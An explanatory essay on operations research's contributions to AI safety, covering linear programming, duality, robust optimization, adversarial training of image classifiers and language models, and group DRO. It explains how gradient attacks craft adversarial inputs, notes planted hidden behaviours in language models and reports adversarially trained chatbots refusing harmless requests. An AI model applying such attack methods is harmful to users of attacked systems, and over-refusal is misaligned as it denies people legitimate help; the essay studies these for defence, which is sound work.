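# What operations research and optimization have contributed to AI safety

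## Operations research and the safety problems it was brought to

Operations research (OR) is the discipline that models decisions mathematically and finds good ones under constraints and uncertainty. Airlines use it to assign crews to flights, and power companies use it to decide which plants to run. Mainly since the 2010s, researchers have also applied its methods to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm. They have trained image classifiers to withstand tampered pictures, proved that a small neural network never gives a dangerous command, and kept the harmfulness of a chatbot's answers below a set level. Most of the mathematics is decades older than these systems, and OR shares it with neighbouring fields. *A Prominent Role for INFORMS in the Age of AI* (INFORMS, 2025), from the main professional society for OR, lists OR among the disciplines on which AI has built,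 along with logic, statistics and economics.

### From wartime planning to linear programming

Operations research takes its name from military operations. In 1937 British scientists at the Bawdsey research station began studying how the country's early-warning radar performed in use, and they later studied how its operators behaved. During the Second World War the physicist Patrick Blackett's staff found that a convoy's losses depended largely on its number of escorts and much less on its size, so a few large convoys were easier to defend than many small ones. In *Synergizing Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research*, Wiberg, Dai and colleagues (2026) count the convoy studies among the field's early successes.

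Modern optimization began just after the war. In 1946 colleagues at the Pentagon challenged George Dantzig, a mathematician advising the US Air Force, to mechanize the planning of deployment, training and supply. Dantzig (1981) recalled in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* that planners had no explicit goal to optimize. Those in charge issued ground rules and the staff followed them, because nobody could compare all the alternatives. Even assigning 70 people to 70 jobs allows more than 10^100 arrangements. In mid-1947 Dantzig replaced the ground rules with a single quantity to minimize. That summer he proposed the simplex method, which moves from one corner of the set of permitted plans to a better one until it reaches the best plan, without listing them all.

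OR has never had sharp borders. It uses mathematical optimization, the study of how to find the largest or smallest value of a function, and also developed much of it. Control theory, which came from engineering, studies how to steer systems over time. Computer scientists met the same problems when they tried to build machines that plan and learn. Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, counts more than 15 communities that work on decisions under uncertainty, each with its own vocabulary and methods.

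### Limits and their prices

A small invented problem is enough to introduce the main ideas. A plant makes two solvents. A tonne of the first earns $5,000 and a tonne of the second $3,000. Each tonne takes an hour on a machine that runs 10 hours a day. The first solvent releases 3 kilograms of a pollutant per tonne and the second releases 1 kilogram, and the plant has a permit for 18 kilograms a day. Profit is the objective, the quantity to maximize. The machine hours and the permit are constraints: requirements with a stated level that a solution must meet, whatever it gains elsewhere. With x and y for the tonnes of each solvent, and money in thousands of dollars, the task is to

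maximize 5x + 3y, subject to x + y ≤ 10 and 3x + y ≤ 18, with x and y at least 0.

The objective and the constraints are all linear in x and y, so this is a linear program. The best plan is 4 tonnes of the first solvent and 6 of the second, which reaches both limits and earns $38,000.

If the regulator cuts the permit to 17 kilograms, the best plan moves to 3.5 and 6.5 tonnes, and profit falls by $1,000 to $37,000. That $1,000 per kilogram is the Lagrange multiplier of the pollution constraint, also called its dual variable or shadow price. Tovey (2020), in *Linear Optimization and Duality*, describes it as the cost of enforcing the constraint, or what an owner would pay for one more unit of the resource. The price stays at $1,000 only between 30 and 10 kilograms. Below 10, the plant has already stopped making the dirtier solvent and can only make less of the cleaner one, so each further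 kilogram removed costs $3,000.

The multipliers solve a second linear program, called the dual. McCarl and Spreen (2020), in *Duality in Linear Programming*, explain that the dual has one variable for every constraint of the original problem and one constraint for every original variable. Here the dual finds the price u per machine hour and the price v per kilogram that minimize the total value of the plant's resources, 10u + 18v, while still covering what each solvent earns (u + 3v ≥ 5 and u + v ≥ 3). The solution is u = 2 and v = 1, for a total of 38, which equals the maximum profit. The two values are equal for any linear program that has an optimal solution.

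Such prices also prove a limit on what any permitted plan can earn, without checking the plans one by one. Doubling the machine-hours constraint and adding the pollution constraint gives 5x + 3y ≤ 38, so no permitted plan can earn more than $38,000. Dantzig first heard of duality from John von Neumann, on a visit to Princeton in October 1947. Von Neumann had just finished a book on the theory of games and guessed that games and linear programs were the same problem.

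If the plant can sell only whole tonnes, the problem becomes an integer program. When only some of the variables must be whole numbers, it is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Both are in general much harder to solve than linear programs, so solvers use relaxations. A relaxation is an easier version of the problem with some constraints loosened, and its best value bounds the best value of the original. Under the 17-kilogram permit, the best plan that allows fractions earns $37,000, so no whole-tonne plan can earn more. A solver then splits the problem into two cases, at most 3 tonnes of the first solvent or at least 4. The relaxation of the first case gives 3 and 7 tonnes, a whole-tonne plan that earns $36,000. The relaxation of the second case gives at most $35,000, so the solver discards that case and stops. This procedure is called branch and bound, and in 1981 Dantzig judged it the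 most successful approach to integer programs in practice.

An owner could also replace the permit with a charge for every kilogram released. This is a fixed penalty, a term added to the objective with a weight chosen in advance, so violations can be traded for performance. At $900 per kilogram, the best plan is to make only the first solvent, which releases 30 kilograms. At $1,100, it is to make only the second, which releases 10. At exactly $1,000, every mix that fills the 10 hours does equally well, so the charge gives no reason to stop at 18 kilograms. Problems with curved objectives usually respond less abruptly, but with a penalty the designer still sets the price and accepts the resulting quantity. A constraint lets the designer set the quantity, which then determines the price. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Assured Autonomy*, a programme for applying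 OR to autonomous AI agents, where they write that "soft penalties are not hard feasibility".

Lagrangian methods find the right price by trial. They start from some multiplier λ, compute the best plan at that price, raise λ if the plan exceeds the limit and lower it if there is room to spare:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (pollution − 18)),

where η is a small step size. In the solvent plant the price ends up hovering around $1,000 while the plan flips between 10 tonnes of one solvent and 10 of the other. Over many rounds the flips average out to 4 and 6 tonnes, which is the correct answer, although on two days in five the plant breaks its permit. So a limit that holds on average is a weaker promise than one that holds every time, and anyone who uses multipliers for safety has to say which of the two they mean.

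Multipliers also work for nonlinear problems. Hugh Everett showed in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963) that they apply to any real-valued objective over any set, with limits on finitely many other quantities. The method may fail to find a solution, but Everett called it "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one. For example, the $1,100 charge does not produce the best plan for an 18-kilogram permit, but the plan it produces is the best one for a 10-kilogram permit.

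### Decisions in sequence

The solvent plant problem involves a single decision. In the summer of 1949, the mathematician Richard Bellman, consulting at the RAND Corporation, began working on problems in which each decision changes the situation for the next one. He named the approach dynamic programming. In autobiographical passages collected by Dreyfus in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (2002), he described the "intriguing thought" that the solution to such a problem is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and not just a list of numbers.

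The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability p(s′|s,a) that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward r(s,a). The value V(s) of a state is the total reward that the best policy can expect from there on, and it satisfies Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over possible next states and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Anyone who can solve this for every state has the best policy, since it is enough to take the action that achieves the maximum. The trouble is the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the situation. In Powell's estimate an exact solution takes under a minute with one variable and up to a year or more with four.

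Reinforcement learning avoids the full calculation by estimating values or policies from experience. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), it differs from classical control in that it starts from data with little prior knowledge, while control theory often assumes that the system's dynamics are known.

Both still need a reward, which can be hard to specify. For problems that involve people, Bellman wrote, "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise". Developers of language models face the same obstacle, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Their standard solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that has learned to predict text, and usually train it further on examples of good answers. The model then produces pairs of answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer.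 Developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score each answer, typically so that the difference between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high scores. In MDP terms, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. With 50,000 possible tokens, ten tokens of text already allow about 10^47 states, which is too many to solve Bellman's equation, so developers have to rely on learning. They usually also subtract a term for drifting too far from the starting model, with a weight they set beforehand, which makes it a fixed penalty in the sense above.

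RLHF is part of mainstream alignment work, which is what leading AI developers and the research groups around them do to make language models behave as intended. AI safety in the broad sense also includes robustness (a classifier's output should not change when someone alters a few pixels), verification (proving that a network's output stays within bounds), fairness between groups of people, and safe control of robots and vehicles. A method can be indispensable to engineers who verify flight controllers and almost unknown to those who train chatbots, so any judgment of OR's influence depends heavily on whether it refers to mainstream alignment or to AI safety in the broad sense.

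### What counts as a contribution

In a 2024 survey by Wiberg and colleagues, 36 INFORMS fellows, 88% of those who answered the question, agreed that operations research (OR) methods are fundamental to improving AI algorithms. This is weak evidence of OR's influence, because the fellows are distinguished members of an OR society judging their own field, and only 45 of the 211 invited took part. Similarities between the mathematics of OR and AI are no better as evidence, because similar mathematics appears in many fields. For example, according to *The communities of sequential decision problems*, a history of these fields, Hamilton and Jacobi introduced Bellman's recursive equation in the 1800s, for problems without randomness.

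A stricter test requires that people in OR or mathematical optimization developed the method, and that a traceable paper or person carried it into work on AI safety. Having the idea first is not enough. Leonid Kantorovich published a monograph on linear programming in 1939, but the Soviet Union neglected it and, as Dantzig recounts in *Linear Programming* (2002), it resurfaced only two decades later, after the main developments in the West had taken place. Bellman gave another reason for caution when he warned that any scientific development can look logical with enough hindsight. He admitted that he should have applied dynamic programming to control theory several years before he did.

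Q-learning, a basic algorithm of reinforcement learning, can be traced in part to a book on dynamic programming, as Christopher Watkins recounts first-hand in *Turing Award 2025*. In 1987, while working in the AI group of a Philips laboratory in England, Watkins came across a 1983 paper by Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson about a program that learned to balance a pole. He could not connect the program to any theory. In the company library he found *Applied Dynamic Programming*, a 1962 book by Bellman and Dreyfus, which taught him what a Markov decision process (MDP) was. The book's methods assumed complete knowledge of the process. Watkins asked what an animal could learn if it lived inside an MDP without knowing its structure, and his answer became a thesis in May 1989.

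Watkins, an AI researcher, took the step from calculation to learning himself, using the model and the idea of an optimal policy from OR. Many of the people who later brought OR methods into AI safety were also computer scientists, so credit for the results is shared. The test also misses methods that are used without citation. Lagrange multipliers, for example, are far older than OR, and an engineer who learned them in a calculus course may not cite anyone. In such cases OR and optimization deserve credit only for what they added, chiefly the theory of duality for inequality constraints and the algorithms that came with it.

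The main candidates are seven lines of work: adversarial training, which prepares a model for the most damaging small change to its input; training to improve performance for the group a model serves worst; verifying neural networks by integer programming; constrained reinforcement learning in simulated control tasks; fine-tuning language models under a limit on harm; fairness constraints on classifiers; and estimating the probability of failures too rare to turn up in ordinary testing.

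## Robust optimization and training against adversarial inputs

The best plan for the solvent plant releases exactly the permitted 18 kilograms of pollutant, so it depends on the emission figures being right. If the first solvent actually releases 3.1 kilograms per tonne, the plant breaks its permit every day. Optimal plans are often right at their limits, and small errors in the data can then make them break those limits by a wide margin. Nemirovski's *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (2012) reports a test on 90 linear programs from the NETLIB library. In 13 of them, random errors of 0.01% in the uncertain data made the supposedly optimal plan violate some constraint by more than 50%.

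Robust optimization is the branch of operations research that handles uncertainty without requiring probabilities. The planner specifies an uncertainty set, which contains the inputs or parameter values a decision must withstand, and chooses the best decision that satisfies the constraints for every value in the set. If the objective is also uncertain, the planner solves a min-max problem, choosing the decision whose worst outcome is least bad, as if an adversary picked the values. Adversarial training applies this idea to neural networks, where the uncertain quantity is the network's input and the adversary may be real.

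### Soyster's idea and the price of robustness

The idea goes back to a four-page technical note, Soyster's *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973). The note defined the permitted plans by requiring one set to lie inside another, instead of by the usual inequalities. In effect, this protects against every coefficient taking its worst value at once. Suppose each solvent's emissions could be up to half a kilogram per tonne above or below the plant's figures. The worst case is then 3.5 kilograms per tonne for the first solvent and 1.5 for the second, and the most profitable plan that still meets the permit is 1.5 tonnes of the first and 8.5 of the second. Profit falls from $38,000 to $33,000.

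According to Nemirovski, the field completely ignored this approach for over two decades, until about 1997. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, then gave it a general theory and described Soyster's version as the most conservative. They preferred ellipsoids to boxes as uncertainty sets because an ellipsoid leaves out the corners of the box, where all the errors reach their extremes together, which seldom happens when the errors are random and independent.

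Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's best-known example is a cantilever arm made of thin bars, designed to be as stiff as possible under one particular load. A different force, one-tenth as large, made the arm over 3,000 times more compliant than it was under the intended load. A robust design removed this weakness and gave up only 0.24% of the stiffness under the intended load. They explained that many practical problems have a large set of nearly optimal solutions. Ordinary optimization picks one at the edge of that set, where a small change in the data can be disastrous, while robust optimization picks one further inside.

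Laurent El Ghaoui and co-workers developed a similar approach in parallel, mainly for problems whose constraints involve matrices. Much of the motivation for this work came from robust control, a field outside OR that designs controllers for imperfectly known machines (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010, *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*).

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim made the degree of caution adjustable in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). In their method, the planner chooses a number Γ and protects against at most Γ coefficients differing from their expected values. With Γ = 1, the solvent plant's plan allows for either emission figure being wrong, but not both. The best plan is then 2 and 8 tonnes, for a profit of $34,000, so this weaker protection costs $4,000 instead of $5,000.

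If the errors are independent and symmetric, the probability that a constraint with n uncertain coefficients fails is at most e^(−Γ²/2n), where Γ is the number of coefficients protected against. With 100 uncertain coefficients, protection against 30 of them keeps the risk below about 1.1%. With only two coefficients, as in the solvent plant, the bound is too loose to be useful.

Bertsimas and colleagues tested how much performance is lost by planning for the worst case. They built portfolios from ten assets, using 300 months of past returns, and compared three robust methods with an exact calculation of the probability of losing money. The exact portfolios cut that probability by at most 2 or 3 percentage points more than the best robust ones. Computing the exact portfolios took 5.2 hours for eight problems, while 600 robust problems took under ten minutes. When the researchers randomly altered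 the returns by up to 2%, one of the robust methods beat the exact portfolio every time. This was a single random trial, though they describe the result as typical.

### Turning the adversary's problem into a constraint

A robust constraint is really an infinite number of constraints, one for each value in the uncertainty set. Duality reduces them to a handful. With Γ = 1, the plant needs

3x + y + (the largest possible extra pollution) ≤ 18.

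For a given plan, the adversary finds the extra pollution by choosing u₁ and u₂, each between 0 and 1 with a sum of at most 1, to maximize 0.5x·u₁ + 0.5y·u₂. From the adversary's side x and y are fixed numbers, so this is a linear program, and it has a dual: minimize z + p₁ + p₂, subject to z + p₁ ≥ 0.5x and z + p₂ ≥ 0.5y, with no variable below 0. Since the two optimal values are equal, a plan is safe against the whole set exactly when some z, p₁ and p₂ satisfy the dual's conditions and also

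3x + y + z + p₁ + p₂ ≤ 18.

Any permitted values of z, p₁ and p₂ give an upper bound on the extra pollution, so the planner does not have to minimize over them. For the plan of 2 and 8 tonnes, z = 4 and p₁ = p₂ = 0 work, since 6 + 8 + 4 = 18. The planner's problem against the adversary is now an ordinary linear program with three more variables.

Whether the robust problem can be solved efficiently depends on the shape of the uncertainty set and the type of constraint. With linear constraints, a set with flat sides gives another linear program, and an ellipsoid gives a slightly harder problem that standard solvers also handle efficiently. With quadratic constraints, the problem is still manageable for a single ellipsoid, but a set with flat sides makes it NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. For convex problems in general, the robust version is intractable. OR researchers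 therefore choose uncertainty sets partly for realism and partly so that they can solve the resulting problem.

### A classifier whose inputs can move

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the sign of the total. Take the weights (3, −1) and the input (1, 1). The total is 2, so the classifier picks the positive class with a margin of 2. Now let an adversary shift each input by at most ε. The most damaging choice lowers the first input by ε and raises the second by ε, which gives

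worst margin = 2 − 3ε − ε = 2 − 4ε.

The worst-case margin is 0.4 at ε = 0.4, so the label does not change, but at ε = 0.6 the margin is −0.4 and the label flips. Computing the worst case again requires no search over perturbations, because the adversary's effect reduces to subtracting ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

The same sum helps explain why tiny changes can fool an image classifier. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If the weights have an average size of 0.1, a shift of 0.03 in every input can move the total by more than 9.

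Machine learning had long used a similar term for another reason. A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the line or plane that best separates two classes. In training it pays a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), for each example, plus a regularization term that grows with the size of the weights. The standard explanation was that this term keeps the classifier simple, so that it does not fit accidents of the training data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that it also amounts to robust optimization. If no line separates the training data perfectly, the following two problems have the same solutions:

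- minimize the worst total hinge loss when an adversary may move the training examples by a combined distance of at most c;
- minimize the ordinary total hinge loss plus c‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the size of the weights in a matching measure.

The proof identifies the adversary's best use of its budget c, the total distance it can move the examples. Moving an example can raise the total loss by at most ‖w‖ per unit of distance, and the adversary can reach that maximum on any example the classifier already gets wrong. Data that no line can separate always contain such an example, so the adversary can do no better than use the whole budget on it, which adds exactly c‖w‖ to the loss.

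This gives the fixed penalty a physical meaning, since its weight is the total disturbance the designer expects. It also suggests how to choose the penalty. Xu and colleagues point out that ordinary regularization assumes disturbances of equal size in all directions. They propose studying how the data really vary, for example by splitting the training set in two and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other.

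In this result, the adversary has one budget for the whole training set, whereas someone attacking a deployed classifier can usually alter every picture separately. If the adversary may move each of m examples by c, the penalty can grow to as much as mc, which Xu and colleagues reject as too conservative for noisy data. Their theorem helps explain why regularized classifiers cope with noise, but regularization alone does not make a classifier safe from attack.

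### Min-max training of deep networks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied the min-max form to deep networks. Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the average loss L small. They trained instead on

minimize over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is a picture, y its correct label and δ a change that the adversary picks from the uncertainty set S. In their experiments S allowed every pixel to change by at most ε.

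For the inner maximum they used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for large constrained problems. PGD starts from a random point within ε of the picture. In each round, it finds which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss and moves every pixel a small step that way. If a pixel ends up more than ε from its original value, PGD moves it back to that limit. After several rounds, the trainer adjusts the network to classify the altered picture correctly. With seven attack steps per picture, as in their CIFAR-10 experiments, this takes roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training.

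A theorem by John Danskin justifies training on the altered picture. If δ* is the alteration that produces the highest loss at the current parameters θ, then a slight move in θ changes the worst-case loss by the same amount as it changes the loss at δ*. The trainer can therefore compute the gradient with δ* held fixed, and a small step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss.

Neither of the theorem's main conditions holds exactly for deep networks. The theorem requires a differentiable loss, and the loss has kinks, but these hardly matter in practice because training almost never lands on one. The more serious problem is that the theorem requires the true maximum, and PGD finds only a local one. So at best, each step improves the network against an adversary confined to the region where that local maximum is the highest point.

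In the solvent plant, the dual gives an upper bound on the damage an adversary can do, so a plan that passes is safe. A deep network's loss is not concave in the pixels, so duality no longer guarantees a bound that matches the worst case. PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so its failure to find a damaging change does not show that none exists. Proving that requires the verification methods described later, or training designed to make such proofs possible.

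Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. It reached many different local maxima, but their losses were nearly the same. Based on these results, they conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients.

Training with a weak inner search did not protect against a stronger attack. A large network trained on one-step attacks, as in earlier research, classified 95.1% of pictures correctly under that kind of attack but 0.0% under the multi-step PGD attack. Network size also mattered, because small networks trained against PGD assigned every picture to the same class.

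On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, their network scored 98.8% on ordinary pictures and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it scored 87.3% on ordinary pictures and 45.8% under attack, with changes of up to 8 on a scale of 255. The same architecture with ordinary training scored 95.2% on ordinary pictures and 3.5% under attack.

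Adversarial training draws explicitly, but only partly, on operations research. Mądry and colleagues frame their work as robust optimization and cite the textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, but they trace the min-max form back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Two groups had already written adversarial training as a min-max problem in 2015, and training on adversarial images is older still. Optimization contributed a precise goal, a stronger method for solving the inner problem, and a reason to expect the procedure to work.

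### Robust accuracy since 2017

Researchers now compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), from September, still calls them the reference benchmark and its standard tool. In April 2026 the leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, included these results:

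| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The conjecture about PGD has held up fairly well, because years of better attacks lowered the 2017 result by less than two percentage points. Many other defences did much worse, and four on the list keep 1.35% accuracy or less.

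*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) produced the best entry, which still relies on adversarial training but uses a much larger network and 300 million synthetic images. Another model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a more specialized attack lowered its score to 73.10%. All such scores are therefore upper limits on true robustness.

Robustness may also have a ceiling below 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes research in which robustness on CIFAR-10 grew with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures also fooled people. In those cases the uncertainty set includes pictures whose original label is arguably no longer right.

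Making a model robust also tends to reduce its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture. On unaltered pictures, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For about half of the models, Bunzel used a related architecture as the baseline. With only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14 points. The exact size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but only two robust models beat their baseline, both by less than half a point.

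The best undefended models reach 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table uses a less accurate undefended model, so this gap looks nearly closed for the best entry.

Robustness reduced the cantilever arm's stiffness by only 0.24%, but it reduces a classifier's accuracy much more. Mądry and colleagues' account of the geometry suggests why. A robust classifier has to keep a whole box around each picture on the correct side of the boundary between classes, which takes a much more complicated boundary than separating the pictures themselves. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's engineering problems had many nearly optimal solutions to choose from, whereas a network of limited size may be unable to represent any boundary that is both accurate and robust.

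### Whether small pixel changes are the right uncertainty set

Critics object that all this progress concerns the wrong threat. An attacker doesn't have to limit pixel changes to 8/255 and can instead rotate the image, repaint the object or cover part of it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites experiments in which shifting hue and saturation, but not brightness, cut the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers to below 10%. Protection can also end abruptly outside the set of perturbations used in training. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resisted perturbations up to the training limit of ε = 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon beyond it.

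The min-max form does not depend on any particular set S. Mądry and colleagues named better measures of perceptual similarity as an important direction for research. In principle, S could contain every picture that a person would still recognize as a cat, but nobody can write that set down. Researchers can add rotations or colour shifts one at a time, but the next attacker may try something else.

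A better argument for testing on small pixel changes is that robustness to them is a minimum requirement. Any realistic set of threats will include them, so a model that fails on the small set also fails on the larger one. The test is still informative, since undefended classifiers score 0.0% and even the best model fails on about a quarter of the images. However, passing it is little evidence of robustness to threats outside the set.

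The objection therefore applies mainly to how researchers chose the uncertainty set, and hardly to robust optimization itself. In OR, the set is supposed to come from knowledge of the application. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give the example of a manufactured part whose dimensions are within 5% of the design. A limit on pixel changes has mostly served to make attacks easy to compute and defences easy to compare. That suits a benchmark, but a company deploying a classifier still has to work out what its own adversaries can do.

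### Language models

Language models lack even a simple set of small perturbations to optimize over, because text consists of separate tokens that can't be changed by a small amount. Finding the exact inner maximum would require searching an astronomical number of possible prompts.

Researchers have got around this by letting the adversary change the numbers inside the model instead of the input text. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its layers then transform these into further lists, called activations. Both can change gradually, so gradient steps work on them much as they do on pixels. The trainer looks for a small change in these numbers that makes the model more likely to give a harmful answer, then adjusts the model to refuse despite the change. Examples of normal conversation in the training data help keep the model useful.

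In published experiments, models trained this way gave harmful answers less often when attacked, including by text prompts not used in training. The method also needed far less computation than searching for adversarial text. Some researchers have used changes to activations to weaken hidden behaviours that they had planted in a model. However, persistent attackers still succeed, and the trained models tend to refuse more harmless requests, much as other adversarially trained models lose accuracy on ordinary inputs.

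The uncertainty set is also a poor match for the threat. A small region around an embedding contains many points that correspond to no text at all, so training covers inputs the model will never receive. The region also leaves out rewordings that a person would read as the same question but whose embeddings are far away. Chatbot developers more commonly train on troublesome prompts that human testers or other models have written. This is adversarial training only in a loose sense, because it has no stated uncertainty set and so supports no definite claim about what the model can withstand. Larger image classifiers are generally more robust, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* notes that larger language models have not shown the same consistent improvement.

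## Worst-case distributions and the worst-served group

A model can also fail without anyone tampering with its inputs, because the mix of people or pictures it is used on differs from the mix in its training data. Neither older method of planning under uncertainty suits this problem well. Stochastic programming, which Dantzig and E. M. L. Beale introduced independently in 1955, optimizes the average outcome but assumes the planner knows the probabilities. Robust optimization uses no probabilities and treats every value in its uncertainty set alike.

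Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) combines the two. The adversary picks a probability distribution from an ambiguity set, which contains all the distributions the planner considers possible, and the planner solves

minimize over x of [ max over P in the ambiguity set of the expected loss of x under P ].

### Scarf's inventory problem

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf, in which a seller must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Suppose each item costs $1, sells for $5 and is worthless if left over, and demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. Scarf's rule is to order 115 items, which earns an average profit of at least $360 under every distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

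If demand D exceeds 115, the seller misses D − 115 sales, which is never more than (D − 90)²/100. The average of that expression depends only on the mean and variance of demand, and is (400 + 10²)/100 = 5. So on average the seller misses at most 5 sales, sells at least 95 items and earns at least 5 × 95 − 115 = $360. No other order can guarantee more, because demand might be 90 with probability 80% and 140 with probability 20%. This distribution has the right mean and variance, and under it no order earns more than $360 on average.

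That last distribution also shows the method's weakness. Few products sell either 90 or 140 units and nothing in between, and a seller with years of records could rule that distribution out.

### Choosing the ambiguity set

Early ambiguity sets, like Scarf's, contained all distributions with given moments, such as a particular mean and variance. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye (2010) worked with moments known only within bounds, for example because the seller estimates them from past sales. But very different distributions can have the same moments, so these sets always include some that the data make implausible.

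Aharon Ben-Tal and co-workers (2013) started from the data instead. Their ambiguity sets contain every distribution close enough to the observed one, as measured by a divergence. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. With a KL set, the adversary can only reweight outcomes that have already been observed. If demand has never been 140, every distribution in the set gives that value zero probability, as *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out.

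The Wasserstein distance removes this limit. It is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the probability moved times the distance it moves. Moving a fifth of the probability from a demand of 100 to a demand of 140 takes 0.2 × 40 = 8 units of effort, even if no one has ever seen a demand of 140. Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn (2018) were among those who extended such sets to continuous quantities. With a radius of zero, the planner optimizes the average over past data. With a large enough radius, the problem becomes ordinary robust optimization over every possible value, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018).

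### The average of the worst cases

A planner who cares about bad outcomes can also minimize the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a stated worst fraction α of cases. If five equally likely cases have losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the worst 40% are the last two, and the CVaR is 7. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that

CVaR = min over β of [ β + (1/α) × average of max(0, loss − β) ].

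In the example, β = 4 gives 4 + 2.5 × 6/5 = 7. The formula lets an optimizer search for the best decision and the best β together, without first sorting the cases.

CVaR is also the worst-case average loss over reweighted data. Suppose an adversary can spread weight over the five cases, but can give no case more than 1/α = 2.5 times its usual share of one-fifth. The average loss is highest when half the weight is on the loss of 10 and half is on the loss of 4, which gives 7. Kuhn and colleagues describe a general theorem behind this, which covers all "coherent" risk measures, including CVaR. CVaR can also be used to limit the harm in a chatbot's worst responses.

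### Average training and worst-group training

Suppose two groups make up 95% and 5% of a model's users. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on the large group and 0.9 on the small one. Model B has losses of 0.2 and 0.3. Ordinary training picks A, whose average loss is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, against 0.205 for B. Training for the worst-served group picks B, whose higher group loss is 0.3, against 0.9 for A.

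Between these extremes, the choice depends on how far the mix of users can shift within the ambiguity set. The two models tie when the small group makes up one-seventh of users, and B is better when the group's share is larger. If everyone in a group has the same loss, B has the lower CVaR whenever α is below 35%.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this idea, called group DRO, to large neural networks. Their ambiguity set contains every possible mix of the groups, so the worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats these steps:

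1. Draw a training example and compute the network's loss on it.
2. Multiply the weight of that example's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm gives more weight to groups with high losses until the network performs better on them, much as the price of pollution rises while the solvent plant exceeds its permit. They found an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group in every round, unstable in some settings. Their algorithm takes less than 5% more time than ordinary training. They draw on optimization research, citing the 2013 paper by Ben-Tal and co-workers for the framework and adapting their convergence proof from a 2009 paper by Nemirovski and others. The proof holds only for convex losses, so it does not cover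 deep networks.

Their best-known test is Waterbirds, a dataset they built by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can classify most pictures correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A network with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on its worst group.

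Group DRO alone was not enough. It raised the worst-group score on Waterbirds to 76.9%, but left it at 41.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The networks were large enough to fit every training picture and failed only on new ones. The training loss was therefore close to zero for all groups, and the adversary could barely raise it by shifting weight between them.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore increased the penalty on large network weights, using 10,000 times the usual value on Waterbirds. A network under such a penalty cannot fit every training example, so the training objective determines which groups the errors fall in. With this penalty, accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds was 21.3% for ordinary training and 84.6% for group DRO. Networks overfit small groups more, so the researchers also gave those groups extra weight in the objective, which raised group DRO's worst-group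 accuracy to 90.5%.
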